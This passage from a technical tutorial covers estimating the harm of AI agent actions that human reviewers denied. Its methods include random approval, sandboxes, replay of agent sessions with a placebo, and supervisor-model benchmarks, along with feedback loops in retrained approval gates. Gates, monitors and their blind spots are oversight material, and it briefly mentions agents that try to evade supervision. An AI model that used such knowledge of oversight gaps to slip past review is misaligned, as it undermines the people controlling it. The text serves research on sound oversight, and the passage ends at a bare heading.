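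The guarantee also requires both harmful and harmless recorded outcomes for every combination of features, so it does not cover deletions in shared storage. The October 2026 draft does not apply the test to real data, so it is not yet clear how often the test would find a better policy in practice.

### When reviewers' differences reveal nothing

Disagreement between reviewers can't narrow the bounds if every reviewer always denies the same kind of action. Suppose A and B each received 250 of the deletions in shared storage and denied them all. The range for the harm rate is then 0% to 100% for each reviewer and for both combined. The instrumental-variable formula becomes zero divided by zero, and there are no approved deletions for contraction to rank and no observed harm rate for a cap on odds to multiply. A third reviewer would help only if that person sometimes approved such deletions.

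Doctors face a similar problem when their expectations determine whether anyone learns a patient's outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) discusses predicting neurological recovery for patients whose outcomes are never observed. Reweighting and inferred labels rely on assumptions that are hard to defend when outcomes are missing because of the judgements the model is meant to support and bedside observations that doctors did not record.

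Users often review only their own agents, so prompts are not randomly assigned to reviewers. A's and B's ranges apply only to their own uploads, and the analyst has no basis for taking their overlap. Averaging the two ranges gives 3% to 43%, the same range the company had before it knew who made each decision. A company could fix this by sending a random share of prompts to a common queue, provided the reviewers there can see enough of the project to judge the prompts.

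Reviewers can disagree about many uploads and still share a blind spot. Suppose neither A nor B recognises the address of a new backup service, so both deny every upload to it. Their disagreements concern other uploads and provide no evidence about the backups, which may all be harmless. An analyst who groups all uploads together may miss this gap, because the group's approval rate is well above zero.

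A shared blind spot can also make reviewers approve harmful actions whose effects nobody notices. In that case, even the worst-case bounds are wrong, because they treat the recorded outcomes as correct. If the company had noticed only half of the harmful uploads that reviewers approved, the true number would be 90 instead of 45, and the range would be 6% to 46% instead of 3% to 43%.

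## Finding out what denied actions would have done

Reviewers denied all 500 deletions in shared storage, so no analysis of the log can show how many would have been harmful, and the company has to collect new evidence. It can let a few denied actions run to learn their outcomes, which researchers call *exploration*. It can also observe something close to the outcome, for example by running a deletion on a copy of the storage. Exploration shows what happens, but any harm it causes is real. Every substitute leaves out part of what would have happened.

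### Approving some denied actions at random

The software should randomise after the reviewer has answered. When a reviewer denies an action, the software still runs it with a small probability, which the company sets for each kind of action. The log records the reviewer's answer, the probability, whether the action ran and, if it did, what happened.

Only chance decides which denied actions run, so they are a fair sample of all denied actions, whatever the reviewers knew that the log omits. The company also knows the probability, so it can reweight the outcomes without estimating a propensity. On average, the running example would give these results:

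| Kind of action | Denied | Chance of running anyway | Ran | Harmful | Each outcome stands for | Estimated harmful among denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine commands | 100 | 10% | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Network uploads | 600 | 10% | 60 | 18 | 10 | 180 |
| Deletions in shared storage | 500 | 5% | 25 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| All | 1,200 | | 95 | 24 | | 290 |

The standard error of the total is about 50, so the estimate would usually fall between 190 and 390 harms. Adding the 124 harms among actions that reviewers approved puts the harm rate of approving everything between 3.1% and 5.2%, compared with worst-case bounds of 1.24% and 13.24%. Getting this narrower range causes 24 extra harms.

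Someone has to inspect all 95 actions afterwards, because missing one harm among the deletions would lower the estimate by 20. The estimate also applies to only one approval at a time, since reviewers still check whatever the agent does next. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if the company stopped reviewing altogether.

### What a more precise answer costs

If the true harm rate is p, the standard error of the estimated rate after n random approvals is √(p(1 − p) / n). Halving the error therefore takes four times as many approvals, which cause about four times as many harms. For deletions with p = 0.2, approving 25 at random causes about five harms and gives a standard error of 8 percentage points, while approving 100 causes about 20 harms and reduces the error to 4 points.

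For uploads, the company needs to know whether more than 17.5% of the denied ones would cause harm, because above that rate, approving all uploads would exceed its 10% limit. Running 50 denied uploads would cause about 15 harms and give a 95% range of roughly 17% to 43%, which still includes 17.5%. Running 100 would cause about 30 harms and narrow the range to 21% to 39%.

A company can cap the damage by stopping after a fixed number of harms instead of a fixed number of trials. Suppose it stops at the fifth harm, which comes on the 25th deletion. Dividing 5 by 25 would overstate the harm rate on average, because the last deletion is always a harmful one. The unbiased estimate is (5 − 1) / (25 − 1), or about 17%.

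### When exploration is worth the harm

Let b be the benefit of a harmless action and c the cost of a harmful one. Approving an action with harm rate p is worth (1 − p)b − pc on average. This is positive only if

p < b / (b + c)

With the earlier values of +1 and −10, the break-even rate is 1/11, or about 9%. Exploration can help only if the company doesn't already know whether the action's rate is above or below this, and if enough similar actions will follow to make up for what is lost in finding out.

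Suppose the company thinks the harm rate for deletions is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. Without more evidence it should keep denying them, since each approval would lose 0.375 on average. A trial of 25 deletions would lose about 9.4 on average. If the company then approves deletions only when at most two of the 25 did harm, it would correctly start approving them 87% of the time if the rate is 5%, and wrongly do so 10% of the time if the rate is 20%. This gains about 0.14 on average for each later deletion, so it would take about 68 more deletions to make up for the trial's expected loss. The agent proposed 500 in the period of the log, so the trial is reasonable. But because the true rate is 20%, the company would lose about 30 on the trial and probably go on denying deletions.

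Exploration is not worth it for actions that nobody can undo. If the loss from wiping a production database is 1,000 times the gain from a successful command, the break-even harm rate is about 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, the company needs about 3,000 harmless trials in a row, because (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. Even if the true rate were half the break-even rate, the chance of 3,000 harmless trials would be only 22%. If the true rate were 1%, the first harm would come after about 100 trials, and the loss would be about ten times the total gain from the earlier trials. The company should use one of the substitutes below or go on denying these actions.

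### Who bears the risk and who has to agree

A lender that approves loans at random, as Monedo did, mainly risks its own money. But if a company lets a denied deletion run, employees who have never used the agent may lose files, and if it lets a denied upload run, customers' data may leak. Because the company gains the knowledge while other people bear much of the harm, a positive average net benefit isn't enough to justify the trial.

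At least two groups should agree in advance to let the software sometimes override a denial. Reviewers have to know about the overrides, because they would otherwise assume that an action they deny won't run. The owners of the files or systems have to accept the risk to their property. The company usually can't ask its customers, so it should exclude any action that could expose their data. It should also exclude actions that break a written rule or the law.

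These exclusions limit what the company learns. If only the owners of well-backed-up folders agree to take part, the measured harm rate applies only to those folders. Reviewers should be able to mark a denial as final, but the company then can't use random approvals to check whether those denials were right. The log should record both kinds of exclusion so that nobody applies the result to actions that had no chance of running.

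### The theory of learning only from what one accepts

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) introduced a mathematical model of this problem. A learner decides whether to taste or discard each apple in a sequence. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes. The learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it, as a company learns an action's outcome only by approving it.

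Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the main result. Suppose that a learner with full feedback would make at most M₊ wrong approvals and M₋ wrong denials. A learner that sees only the outcomes of approved cases can then keep its expected mistakes over T cases to at most

M₊ + 2√(T · M₋)

The square root comes from balancing wrong approvals against wrong denials. Suppose the learner approves each case it would otherwise deny with probability ε. Over T cases, this causes at most εT wrong approvals. If its rule wrongly denies some kind of case, the learner can detect the error only when it approves a case of that kind, which takes 1/ε such cases on average. With M₋ such errors in its rule, it makes about M₋/ε wrong denials. The sum εT + M₋/ε is smallest when ε = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T · M₋).

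The best exploration rate is lower when the company will use what it learns for longer. With four errors to discover, the best rate is 2% for 10,000 actions and 0.2% for a million. The second term rises from 400 mistakes to 4,000, but it becomes a much smaller share of the total.

The result weights all mistakes equally. If a wrong approval is c times as bad as a wrong denial, the same reasoning gives a total harm equivalent to 2√(cT · M₋) wrong denials. For the 10,000 actions, that is about 1,260 with c = 10 and about 12,600 with c = 1,000. The second figure is worse than denying everything, which could cause at most 10,000 wrong denials. This agrees with the break-even calculation for irreversible actions.

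No method can guarantee that mistakes grow more slowly than the square root of the number of actions. An opponent who knows the learner's method could present 10,000 actions in up to 100 blocks of 100 identical actions. If the learner is likely to approve at least one action in a block, the opponent makes the whole block harmful. Otherwise the opponent makes the block harmless, and the learner probably denies all 100 actions wrongly. On average, the learner therefore makes either about half a mistake in each of 100 blocks or about 50 mistakes in one block.

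#### Where learning is cheap

Raman and colleagues show that the number of mistakes a learner makes over T actions depends on which rules it considers possible. When one of those rules is always right, the number stays constant, grows as √T or grows in proportion to T. If the learner knows that all kinds of action are harmless except one, it can approve everything until it meets the exception, so it makes one mistake. If it knows that all kinds are harmful except one, it would still make only one mistake with full feedback, but with feedback only on approvals the number grows as √T. Routine commands resemble the first case, and deletions in shared storage may resemble the second.

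Raman and colleagues also settle what happens when no rule is always right, which Helmbold and colleagues had left open. They then measure *regret*, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best available rule, and it also grows roughly as √T. One of their algorithms chooses among a set of rules and always has a small chance of approving any action. With 100 rules and 10,000 actions, it would approve at least 1.5% of the actions it would otherwise deny, and its expected number of mistakes would exceed that of the best rule by at most 644. This is a worst-case guarantee, so the usual figure may be much lower.

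*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner that chooses the order of the cases. Depending on the problem, the number of mistakes over n cases can then stay constant or grow at most logarithmically, roughly as √n, or in proportion to n. Choosing the order helps a great deal if, for example, every deletion below some unknown size is harmless and every larger one is harmful. The company can approve deletions from smallest to largest and stop at the first harmful one, making only one mistake. If the sizes arrive in the worst possible order, even a learner with full feedback can be wrong half the time. Choosing the order helps much less when any one deletion could be the only harmless one, because a harmful result then provides no information about the others. When no rule is always right, the √n growth remains even if the learner chooses the order.

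#### Exploring where the answer is uncertain

If the company approves actions at random at a fixed rate, it keeps risking harm to learn what it already knows. *Thompson sampling* avoids this by drawing a harm rate at random from those that are still plausible and approving the action if that rate is below the break-even rate. If the company starts by treating every harm rate for deletions from 0% to 100% as equally likely, it would approve about 9% of them. After 25 approved deletions, five of which caused harm, it would approve only 2.6%. The software can record the approval probabilities, so the outcomes remain usable for later estimates.

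Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, prove that the regret of Thompson sampling grows at most in proportion to √(dT log T), where d is the number of features and T is the number of decisions. They allow some mistakes to be worse than others, and in their simulations an approximate version of Thompson sampling did better than existing methods. Their proof assumes that harm follows a logistic model of the recorded features, so it doesn't account for anything only the reviewers knew.

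When a company checks for card fraud, it gets immediate information about a payment only by investigating it. Investigating is also the cautious choice, so a worried company learns quickly. In an approval log, the cautious choice is to deny the action, which provides no information about what the action would have done.

Grant and Leslie also place apple tasting within a wider classification of learning problems as trivial, easy, hard or hopeless. It is easy because its regret grows as √T. In a hopeless problem, regret grows in proportion to T because no available choice reveals what the learner needs to know. A company puts itself in this position if it never approves deletions and never tests them in some other way.

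### An exploration bonus in hiring

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) applied these ideas to choosing applicants for interviews at a large American company. They trained models on 48,719 applications from before 2018, of which 2,617 had led to an interview. They then simulated choices among 39,947 applications from 2018 and 2019. They counted an interview as a success if the applicant received and accepted a job offer.

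One model selected the applicants with the highest predicted chance of success. The other added a bonus for uncertainty, so that of two applicants with the same prediction, it ranked the one whose prediction was less certain higher. In the usual version of this method, the score is the prediction plus α√(xᵀV⁻¹x), where x is the applicant's features, V summarises the features of past cases and α sets the size of the bonus. If each applicant belonged to just one category, the bonus would be α/√n, where n is the number of past cases in that category. Applicants with unusual backgrounds therefore receive a larger bonus.

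| Who chose the applicants | Estimated share hired after interview | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Model without a bonus | 32% | 4.2% |
| Model with a bonus | 27% | 24.3% |

The model that explored produced about five fewer successful hires per 100 interviews than the model that did not. It still did far better than the recruiters, and it selected many more applicants from groups with few past interviews, although it was not designed to favour them. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the models' inputs, the model with the exploration bonus still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

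The study does not show what exploration would have taught the company, because the researchers worked with old records. Those records had no outcomes for applicants the recruiters had turned down, so each model could learn only from applicants it chose whom the recruiters had also interviewed. The success rates in the table also depend on reweighting, which assumes ignorable denial. That assumption is more plausible here than for uploads, because recruiters saw little beyond the recorded application. Applicants were also randomly assigned to recruiters, and those chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones. In a separate test with simulated changes in applicants' quality over time, Li and colleagues found that the exploring models learned about the changes more effectively.

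A bonus of this kind would be dangerous in an approval gate. The log has 900 outcomes for uploads and none for deletions in shared storage, so the bonus would be largest for deletions, the kind of action with the highest harm rate. An unsuccessful interview takes some of the recruiters' time and gives the applicant a chance, but after a bad deletion somebody loses their files. The bonus also makes each choice deterministic, so the log would lack the known approval probabilities that make random approvals useful for evaluating other gates.

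### Running the action in a sandbox

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment in which commands can't affect real systems. The company can copy the relevant files into one, run a denied command there and compare the files before and after. This works well for detecting harms that a command causes directly on the machine, such as deleting the wrong folder or overwriting settings. The company can test all 500 deletions this way, rather than only a sample of 25.

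The company still has to decide which changes count as harm. The sandbox shows which files a deletion removed, but not whether a colleague will need one of them next month. For uploads, the company can send the files to a dummy server and check whether they contain customer data, but this doesn't show who controls the real address or what they would do with the data.

Sandboxes usually contain no real passwords or access keys, so a script that searches for keys and sends them elsewhere will find nothing and appear harmless. A partial fix is to plant fake keys that raise an alarm when someone uses them. A script may also try to contact an outside service, get blocked by the sandbox, and stop before it does any damage.

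A simple alternative for deletions uses the real system. The software moves the files to a hidden folder for 90 days and records whether anyone asks for them or any program fails without them. This makes the deletion reversible, so the company can run far more trials. The method misses files that people need only once a year, and it is useless when the deletion is meant to destroy sensitive data.

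### Restoring a saved state and replaying

An action's effect may depend on what the agent does next, so the company may need to continue the session from the point of the denial. Zhao and colleagues did this by rerunning agents from saved copies of a sandbox. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) adds a control that any such experiment should include.

Canale and Soulis built a simulated back office for an online retailer, in which an agent issues refunds, cancels orders, sends emails and adjusts stock. To test a different action at some step, the software restores the exact state before that step by repeating every earlier action and checking that each response matches the original. It then substitutes the new action and lets the same agent carry on five times. For comparison, it restores the state again, repeats the agent's original action and lets the agent carry on five more times. They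 call these comparison runs a *placebo*. The effect of the change is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate in the placebo.

The placebo is important because a language model's behavior varies from one attempt to the next. When failed sessions were restarted from a random step with nothing changed, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the placebo, those recoveries would have looked like effects of the intervention.

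The researchers used 62 failures that had persisted over repeated attempts, averaging 66 steps each. They asked 13 models to study each failed session and propose one replacement action. The actions proposed by xAI's Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

They also tested live supervision, which is closer to approving and denying. A supervising model saw each irreversible action before it ran and could replace one action per session, without knowing how the session would end. The test included the 62 failures and 25 sessions that would have succeeded without intervention. The net score is the average effect over all 87 sessions, minus five points for each intervention.

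| Supervisor | Failing sessions in which it intervened | Effect on failing sessions | Successful sessions in which it intervened | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 points | 2 of 25 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 points | 3 of 25 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 points | 1 of 25 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 points | 8 of 25 | +19.7 |
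| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 points | 3 of 25 | +18.1 |

The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing session but rescued fewer than half of those sessions. An audit that counted only interventions would have rated the supervisors almost perfect. The experiment also measures the effect of unnecessary interventions, which an ordinary log can't show. Apart from the five-point penalty, these interventions did no harm on average, because the agent usually completed the task anyway.

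GPT-6.1 Sol was better at diagnosing failures afterwards (+45.2 points) than at preventing them (+30.6 on the same sessions). It tended to intervene early and make the agent look something up, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. A company should therefore be careful about judging its live reviewers by how well they explain past incidents.

To apply the method to a denied action, the company would restore the state before the prompt, let the action run and continue the session several times. It would then do the same with the action denied and compare the rates of harm. Five continuations give only a rough estimate for any single action, since the standard error of each rate can be as high as 22 percentage points. Averages over many actions are more reliable.

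Exact restoration was possible because the back office is a deterministic program whose entire state fits in one data structure. A real company would have to save the machine's state before each prompt, and even then could not restore a customer's inbox, a supplier's website or colleagues' edits to the same files. Canale and Soulis also kept only sessions whose outcomes were stable when restarted, and the failures were unintentional, so the results may not apply to agents that behave erratically or try to evade supervision.

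### Following up rejected cases

Sometimes we can learn something about a rejected case without running the action. Kamat (2026), in *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling*, studied a trading system that screens newly launched cryptocurrency tokens and rejects most of them. A rejected token still has a market price, so a separate program can track it. Over nearly nine days in April 2026, the system made 2,997 rejections involving 457 tokens, and the program recorded 67,000 observations.

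Only 1,455 of the rejections (48.55%) had a matching price record, and coverage varied from 33% to 72% across the system's larger filters. These gaps came from how the program kept its records. In October 2026 Kamat corrected the schedule described in the previous version. The program had checked prices every ten minutes for at most 24 hours, not for 8.6 days. It had kept only one record per token, so each new rejection of a token ended the follow-up of the previous one. Another 731 rejections came before the program took its first sample.

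An agent's log could easily have the same flaw. If an agent proposes the same denied command five times and the software files follow-up records by command, four of the five denials will lose their records. Each denial needs its own identifier, and the follow-up process has to be in place before the first denial.

Even complete records would not show how a trade would have turned out. Buying a token in a small market can push up its price, and the order may not go through at the expected price or at all. Kamat therefore reports observed prices and makes no claim about the profit from a hypothetical trade.

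Follow-up works for agents when the relevant events happen even though the action was denied. The company can check whether anyone opened the files that the agent wanted to delete, whether security researchers later reported a package that it wanted to install, or whether the user carried out the denied action by hand. Actions carried out by hand have real outcomes, but users probably choose the ones they consider safe, so the harm rate among these actions would be lower than among all denied actions. The harm rate among approved actions is too low for the same reason.

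### Asking experts what would have happened

When nobody can run or observe an action, the company can ask people to estimate its outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* uses such estimates in a study of 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors had withdrawn or limited treatment, or another fatal condition had intervened, so nobody knows whether the patient would have recovered. Three to five experts read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Each expert chose one of seven probability ranges, and the researchers averaged the answers.

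The researchers then compared models trained with and without these estimates. For patients with known outcomes, they measured how well each model ranked the patients (AUC) and how accurate its probabilities were (the Brier score, or average squared error, where lower is better). For the other patients, they measured the average distance between each model's predictions and the experts' estimates.

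| Neural network | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Distance from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderately aligned with experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strongly aligned with experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The model trained only on known outcomes gave patients with unknown outcomes a far higher chance of recovery than the experts did. Strong alignment closed that gap but made the probabilities for patients with known outcomes less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. Part of this loss of accuracy came from another setting, which counted each observed bad outcome 32 times. The AUC hardly changed because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, so a team that checked only AUC would have missed the problem.

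The experts may also be wrong. Doctors limited treatment partly because they expected a poor outcome, and experts with similar training may share their pessimism, so closer agreement with the experts is only weak evidence that a model is more accurate. Similarly, experts who estimate the harm from denied deletions may be alarmed by the word "delete", as the reviewers were.

A small random trial can correct such a bias. Suppose experts estimate the risk of all 500 deletions before any run, and their average estimate is 35%. The company then runs 25 at random, and five (20%) do harm. The experts' average estimate for those 25 was 34%, which is 14 points too high. Subtracting 14 points from 35% gives a corrected estimate of 21% for all 500. This is the doubly robust estimator from earlier, now with real outcomes for some of these deletions. If the experts' estimates account for half of the variation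 in outcomes, the standard error falls from 8 points to about 5.7. Without the experts, the company would have needed to run 50 random deletions, with about ten harms, to reach the same precision.

### Choosing a method for each kind of action

The choice depends mainly on whether the company can undo the action and whether the harm stays within systems whose owners have agreed to the trial.

| Kind of action | Suitable method | What it misses |
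|---|---|---|
| Edits and commands in a project with backups | Random approval with a recorded probability | Harm that nobody notices, and the effects of removing review altogether |
| Deletions in shared storage | Hidden folder for 90 days, with the owners' consent | Files that people need only rarely |
| Deletions of data that must disappear at once | Sandbox copy, then expert estimates | Colleagues' later needs |
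| Installing packages or running unfamiliar scripts | Sandbox with fake keys, then follow-up of security reports | Attacks that need real secrets or outside services |
| Uploads within the company | Random approval, if the data's owners agree | Data whose owners refused |
| Uploads to outside addresses | Dummy server, then expert estimates about the recipient | What the recipient would do with the data |
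| Refunds, orders and emails to customers | Replay in a simulated back office, with a placebo | Customers' reactions |
| Trades and purchases at public prices | Follow-up of the price after each denial | The order's own effect on the price, and whether it would have gone through |
| Changes to production databases without a backup | Restored copy and expert estimates, never random approval | Live traffic and connected systems |

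## Retraining on a log that the model itself has shaped

Once a company deploys a trained gate, the gate determines which actions run and therefore which outcomes the next log contains. If the company retrains the gate on that log, an early mistake can keep the evidence that would reveal it out of the log. This *feedback loop* corrects some mistakes and makes others permanent, depending on what the company can observe after each decision.

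### Two ways a blind spot becomes permanent

Suppose the company in the running example replaces its reviewers with a gate that approves any kind of action with an estimated harm rate below 10%. The estimated rate for uploads, based on the reviewers' log, is 5%, so the gate approves all 1,500 in the next batch, and 225 of them do harm. The effect of retraining on this batch depends on how many of those harms someone notices.

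| | Every harm noticed | One harm in five noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the reviewers' log | 5% | 5% |
| Uploads the gate approves | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Harmful uploads | 225 | 225 |
| Harms in the new log | 225 | 45 |
| Estimate after retraining | 15% | 3% |
| Next decision | Deny all | Approve all |

If the company notices every harm, the gate corrects itself after one round. If it notices one in five, the estimate falls from 5% to 3% and stays there in later rounds, so the gate seems to have made uploads safer. The company may well notice fewer harms once the reviewers are gone, because a person who has just approved an upload is in a good position to notice if it goes wrong. The gate corrects itself only if the company notices at least two thirds of the harms (10% divided by 15%).

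Old data can delay the correction. If the company trains on the reviewers' log and the gate's log together, the estimate is 270 / 2,400, or 11.25%, which is high enough to stop the approvals. But if the reviewers had already produced ten logs of the same size, it would take six rounds of the gate's logs, with 1,350 harmful uploads, for the combined estimate to reach 10%.

The gate has no outcomes for deletions in shared storage. If it denies every action it has no evidence about, it denies all 500 deletions, and the next log has no outcomes for them either. Denying the whole group is defensible, since 20% would do harm. But suppose 300 of the deletions remove old temporary files and only 2% of those would do harm. Retraining would never reveal that the gate could safely approve these 300.

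A *blind spot* is a kind of action on which decisions are consistently wrong but the errors don't appear in the log. It can become permanent because nobody notices the harm from approved actions, or because denials keep anyone from learning that an action is harmless. Correcting the first problem can cause the second. Once the gate starts denying uploads, it gets no new outcomes for them, so its estimate of their harm rate stays at 15% even if a better version of the agent lowers the true rate to 2%.

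### Runaway patrols in predictive policing

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed a similar loop in software that directs police patrols. Officers find crime where they go, the software learns from what they find, and it sends them back to the same places.

Their model is an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day an officer draws a ball, returns it and visits the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The mix of colours represents the software's current estimate of where crime happens.

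If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, patrols settle at a random split, when they should settle at half each. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, all patrols eventually go to the neighbourhood with the 11% rate. An officer who chose where to go by tossing a coin would learn both rates correctly.

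Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because these reports reach the police wherever the officers are. Let λ be the first neighbourhood's true share of crime, and let κ be the total weight of reported crimes in the data divided by the weighted difference between the neighbourhoods in discovered crimes. The first neighbourhood's long-run share of patrols is then

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ]

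If two areas have crime rates of 10% and 11%, the fair share for the area with the lower rate is 47.6%. That area gets 46.4% if reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, but only 37.6% if reported crimes have a tenth of the weight.

Police patrols sent to places with recorded crime find more crime there. An approval gate has the opposite feedback loop, because recorded harm leads to denials, and the outcomes of denied actions are not observed. Colleagues' complaints provide information about harm, as residents' reports do about crime, but only for approved actions.

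Reweighting can sometimes remove a feedback loop. *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (2021) simulates a system that recommends papers to cite and learns from users' responses to its own recommendations. Over repeated training, the share of recommended papers that came from other fields shrank. An estimator that corrected for which papers users had been shown kept that share stable. Reweighting would not help with deletions, because they have no outcomes to reweight.

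### Measures that improve while the model gets worse

A company that monitors only its approved actions may think its gate is improving when it is getting worse. Scarone and Baeza-Yates simulated this in lending in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (2025). They used data on 30,000 customers in Taiwan, 31,389 loans from the Chinese platform PPDai and 121,974 loans from Lending Club. For each dataset, they trained a model on a random sample of 6,000 to 60,000 people, drew new applicants, added only those it accepted to the training data, and retrained the model. They compared this model with an "oracle" that learned from all applicants.

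The oracle's results stayed roughly constant. The other model's accuracy fell in most cases, but its *recall*, the share of good borrowers it accepted, rose substantially in the recorded data, and so did the share of loans that went to people who defaulted.

Recall rose because, after the first random sample, the only good borrowers added to the data were those the model had accepted. Suppose the first sample contains 1,000 good borrowers and the model accepts 800, a recall of 80%. Another 2,000 good borrowers apply in later rounds, and the model again accepts 80%. The 1,600 accepted borrowers enter the data and the 400 rejected ones do not, so recorded recall rises to 2,400 / 2,600, or 92%, even though the model hasn't changed.

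In a second study, *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested several reject inference methods over repeated retraining, using two machine-learning methods and data from the same three sources. This time accuracy rose while recall collapsed. The result seems to contradict the first study because this one focused on the model's ability to screen out defaulters, which got worse. A model that accepts more and more people finds more of the good borrowers but also misses more of the bad ones.

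Accuracy can rise while this happens because harmful cases are rare. The reviewers in the running example made 1,034 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, an accuracy of 89.7%, and caught 70% of harmful actions. A gate that approved everything would catch no harmful actions, but it would make only 414 mistakes, an accuracy of 95.9%.

Scarone and Baeza-Yates propose that lenders approve a fraction of the applicants they would otherwise reject and observe the outcomes. Accuracy was highest without this exploration, but exploration helped the model screen out defaulters. Approving 2% to 5% of rejected applicants was enough to diagnose how severe the feedback loop was, at almost no cost to the lender.

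For the company's 1,200 denials, that would mean running 24 to 60 denied actions, of which about 6 to 15 would cause harm. How serious this is depends on what those harms are. With 24 actions, the standard error of the harm rate is about 9 percentage points. This is precise enough to show that most denied actions are harmless, but not to decide about deletions, because only about ten of them would run.

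Fairness measures can mislead in the same way. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, consider a rule that qualified applicants from two groups should have the same chance of acceptance. If an analyst checks this only among accepted applicants, the gap between the groups' acceptance rates is always zero, because everyone in the data was accepted. Similarly, a gate could approve 90% of one team's harmless actions and 60% of another's, and data on approved actions alone would show no gap.

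Filling in missing outcomes with a model's predictions introduces a different error. If r is a group's denial rate and ε is the model's average error on that group's denied cases, the measured gap between two groups' outcome rates differs from the true gap by r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀. Suppose the gate denies 40% of one team's actions and 10% of another's, and the model overestimates the risk of each team's denied actions by 20 percentage points. The measured gap in harm rates is then off by 6 points, even though the model is equally wrong about both teams.

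Valdrighi and colleagues estimate this error from cases that at least one earlier policy accepted. A lenient reviewer's old approvals can therefore provide evidence about actions that the current gate denies. In partly simulated tests, their algorithm performed nearly as well as one given every outcome. It also encouraged exploration, which is necessary for learning from an approval log when every earlier policy denied the same actions.

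### A learner that sees only confirming cases

So far we have assumed that the agent proposes the same actions whatever the gate does. In practice it may respond to the gate, as borrowers respond to a lender. *Performative prediction* is the study of models that change the population they make predictions about. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining can still converge to a stable model. Each round multiplies the distance from that model by at most εβ/γ, where ε measures how strongly the population responds to the model, β how strongly the training depends on the data, and γ how steeply the loss curves around its minimum. Retraining converges if εβ/γ is below 1.

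The theorem assumes that the company sees every outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong when it doesn't, even if nobody responds to the model. Loan applicants are of two kinds, x = 1 (10% of applicants) and x = −1 (90%), and all of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and a maximum B. It estimates the probability of repayment as σ(θx) and accepts anyone whose score, θx, is at least zero.

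If the lender saw every outcome, training would give θ = 0, and the lender would accept everyone. But if θ starts above zero, the lender accepts only applicants with x = 1. They all repay, which seems to confirm the model, and training raises θ to B. With B = 3, the model gives applicants with x = −1 a 5% chance of repaying, although all of them would. The average loss is then 0.05 on accepted applicants but 2.75 on all applicants, compared with 0.69 for both at θ = 0.

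The example is artificial because its model has only one adjustable number and so cannot rate both kinds of applicant as likely to repay. A more flexible model might avoid this problem. The example still proves that retraining on accepted cases can lead to a model as far as possible from the right one, however much data the lender collects.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping rejected applicants in the training data and giving each one close to the worst loss compatible with a range of repayment probabilities. They derive the range from similar accepted applicants, assuming gradual change as Khan and colleagues do. The model eventually stays within κ / (1 − η) of the stable model, where κ is the largest error that missing outcomes can cause in one round and η is εβ/γ. With η = 0.5, for example, this bound is twice the largest single-round error. The researchers do not prove that the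 model stops changing.

They tested the method in a simulation based on real credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Its results came close to those of a lender that knew every outcome, and the ranges for rejected applicants narrowed to about 8 percentage points on average. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did no better than training on the latest accepted applicants. A doubly robust method diverged, perhaps because the lender used a fixed cut-off and so left no overlap.

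The main tests assumed that the lender knew how much repayment rates could differ between similar applicants. A lender cannot learn this from accepted cases alone, so in another test the researchers estimated it from a small set of randomly accepted applicants. A company would likewise need to approve a few requests at random before it could use its evidence about routine deletions to judge deletions in shared storage.

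A company could instead use a newer model to score the cases that an older one blocked. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for payment fraud. It trains a policy on approved payments with known outcomes and on blocked payments with scores from the newest fraud models. Over four months, the policy's dollar-weighted precision averaged 6.83 percentage points higher than the existing system's and 3.36 points higher than that of a policy trained on approved payments alone. But the paper warns that this method can pass on the old policy's bias if the original blocks depended on information that the newest models lack. In the running example, reviewers' denials of uploads depended on such information.

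### Decisions that change the outcome

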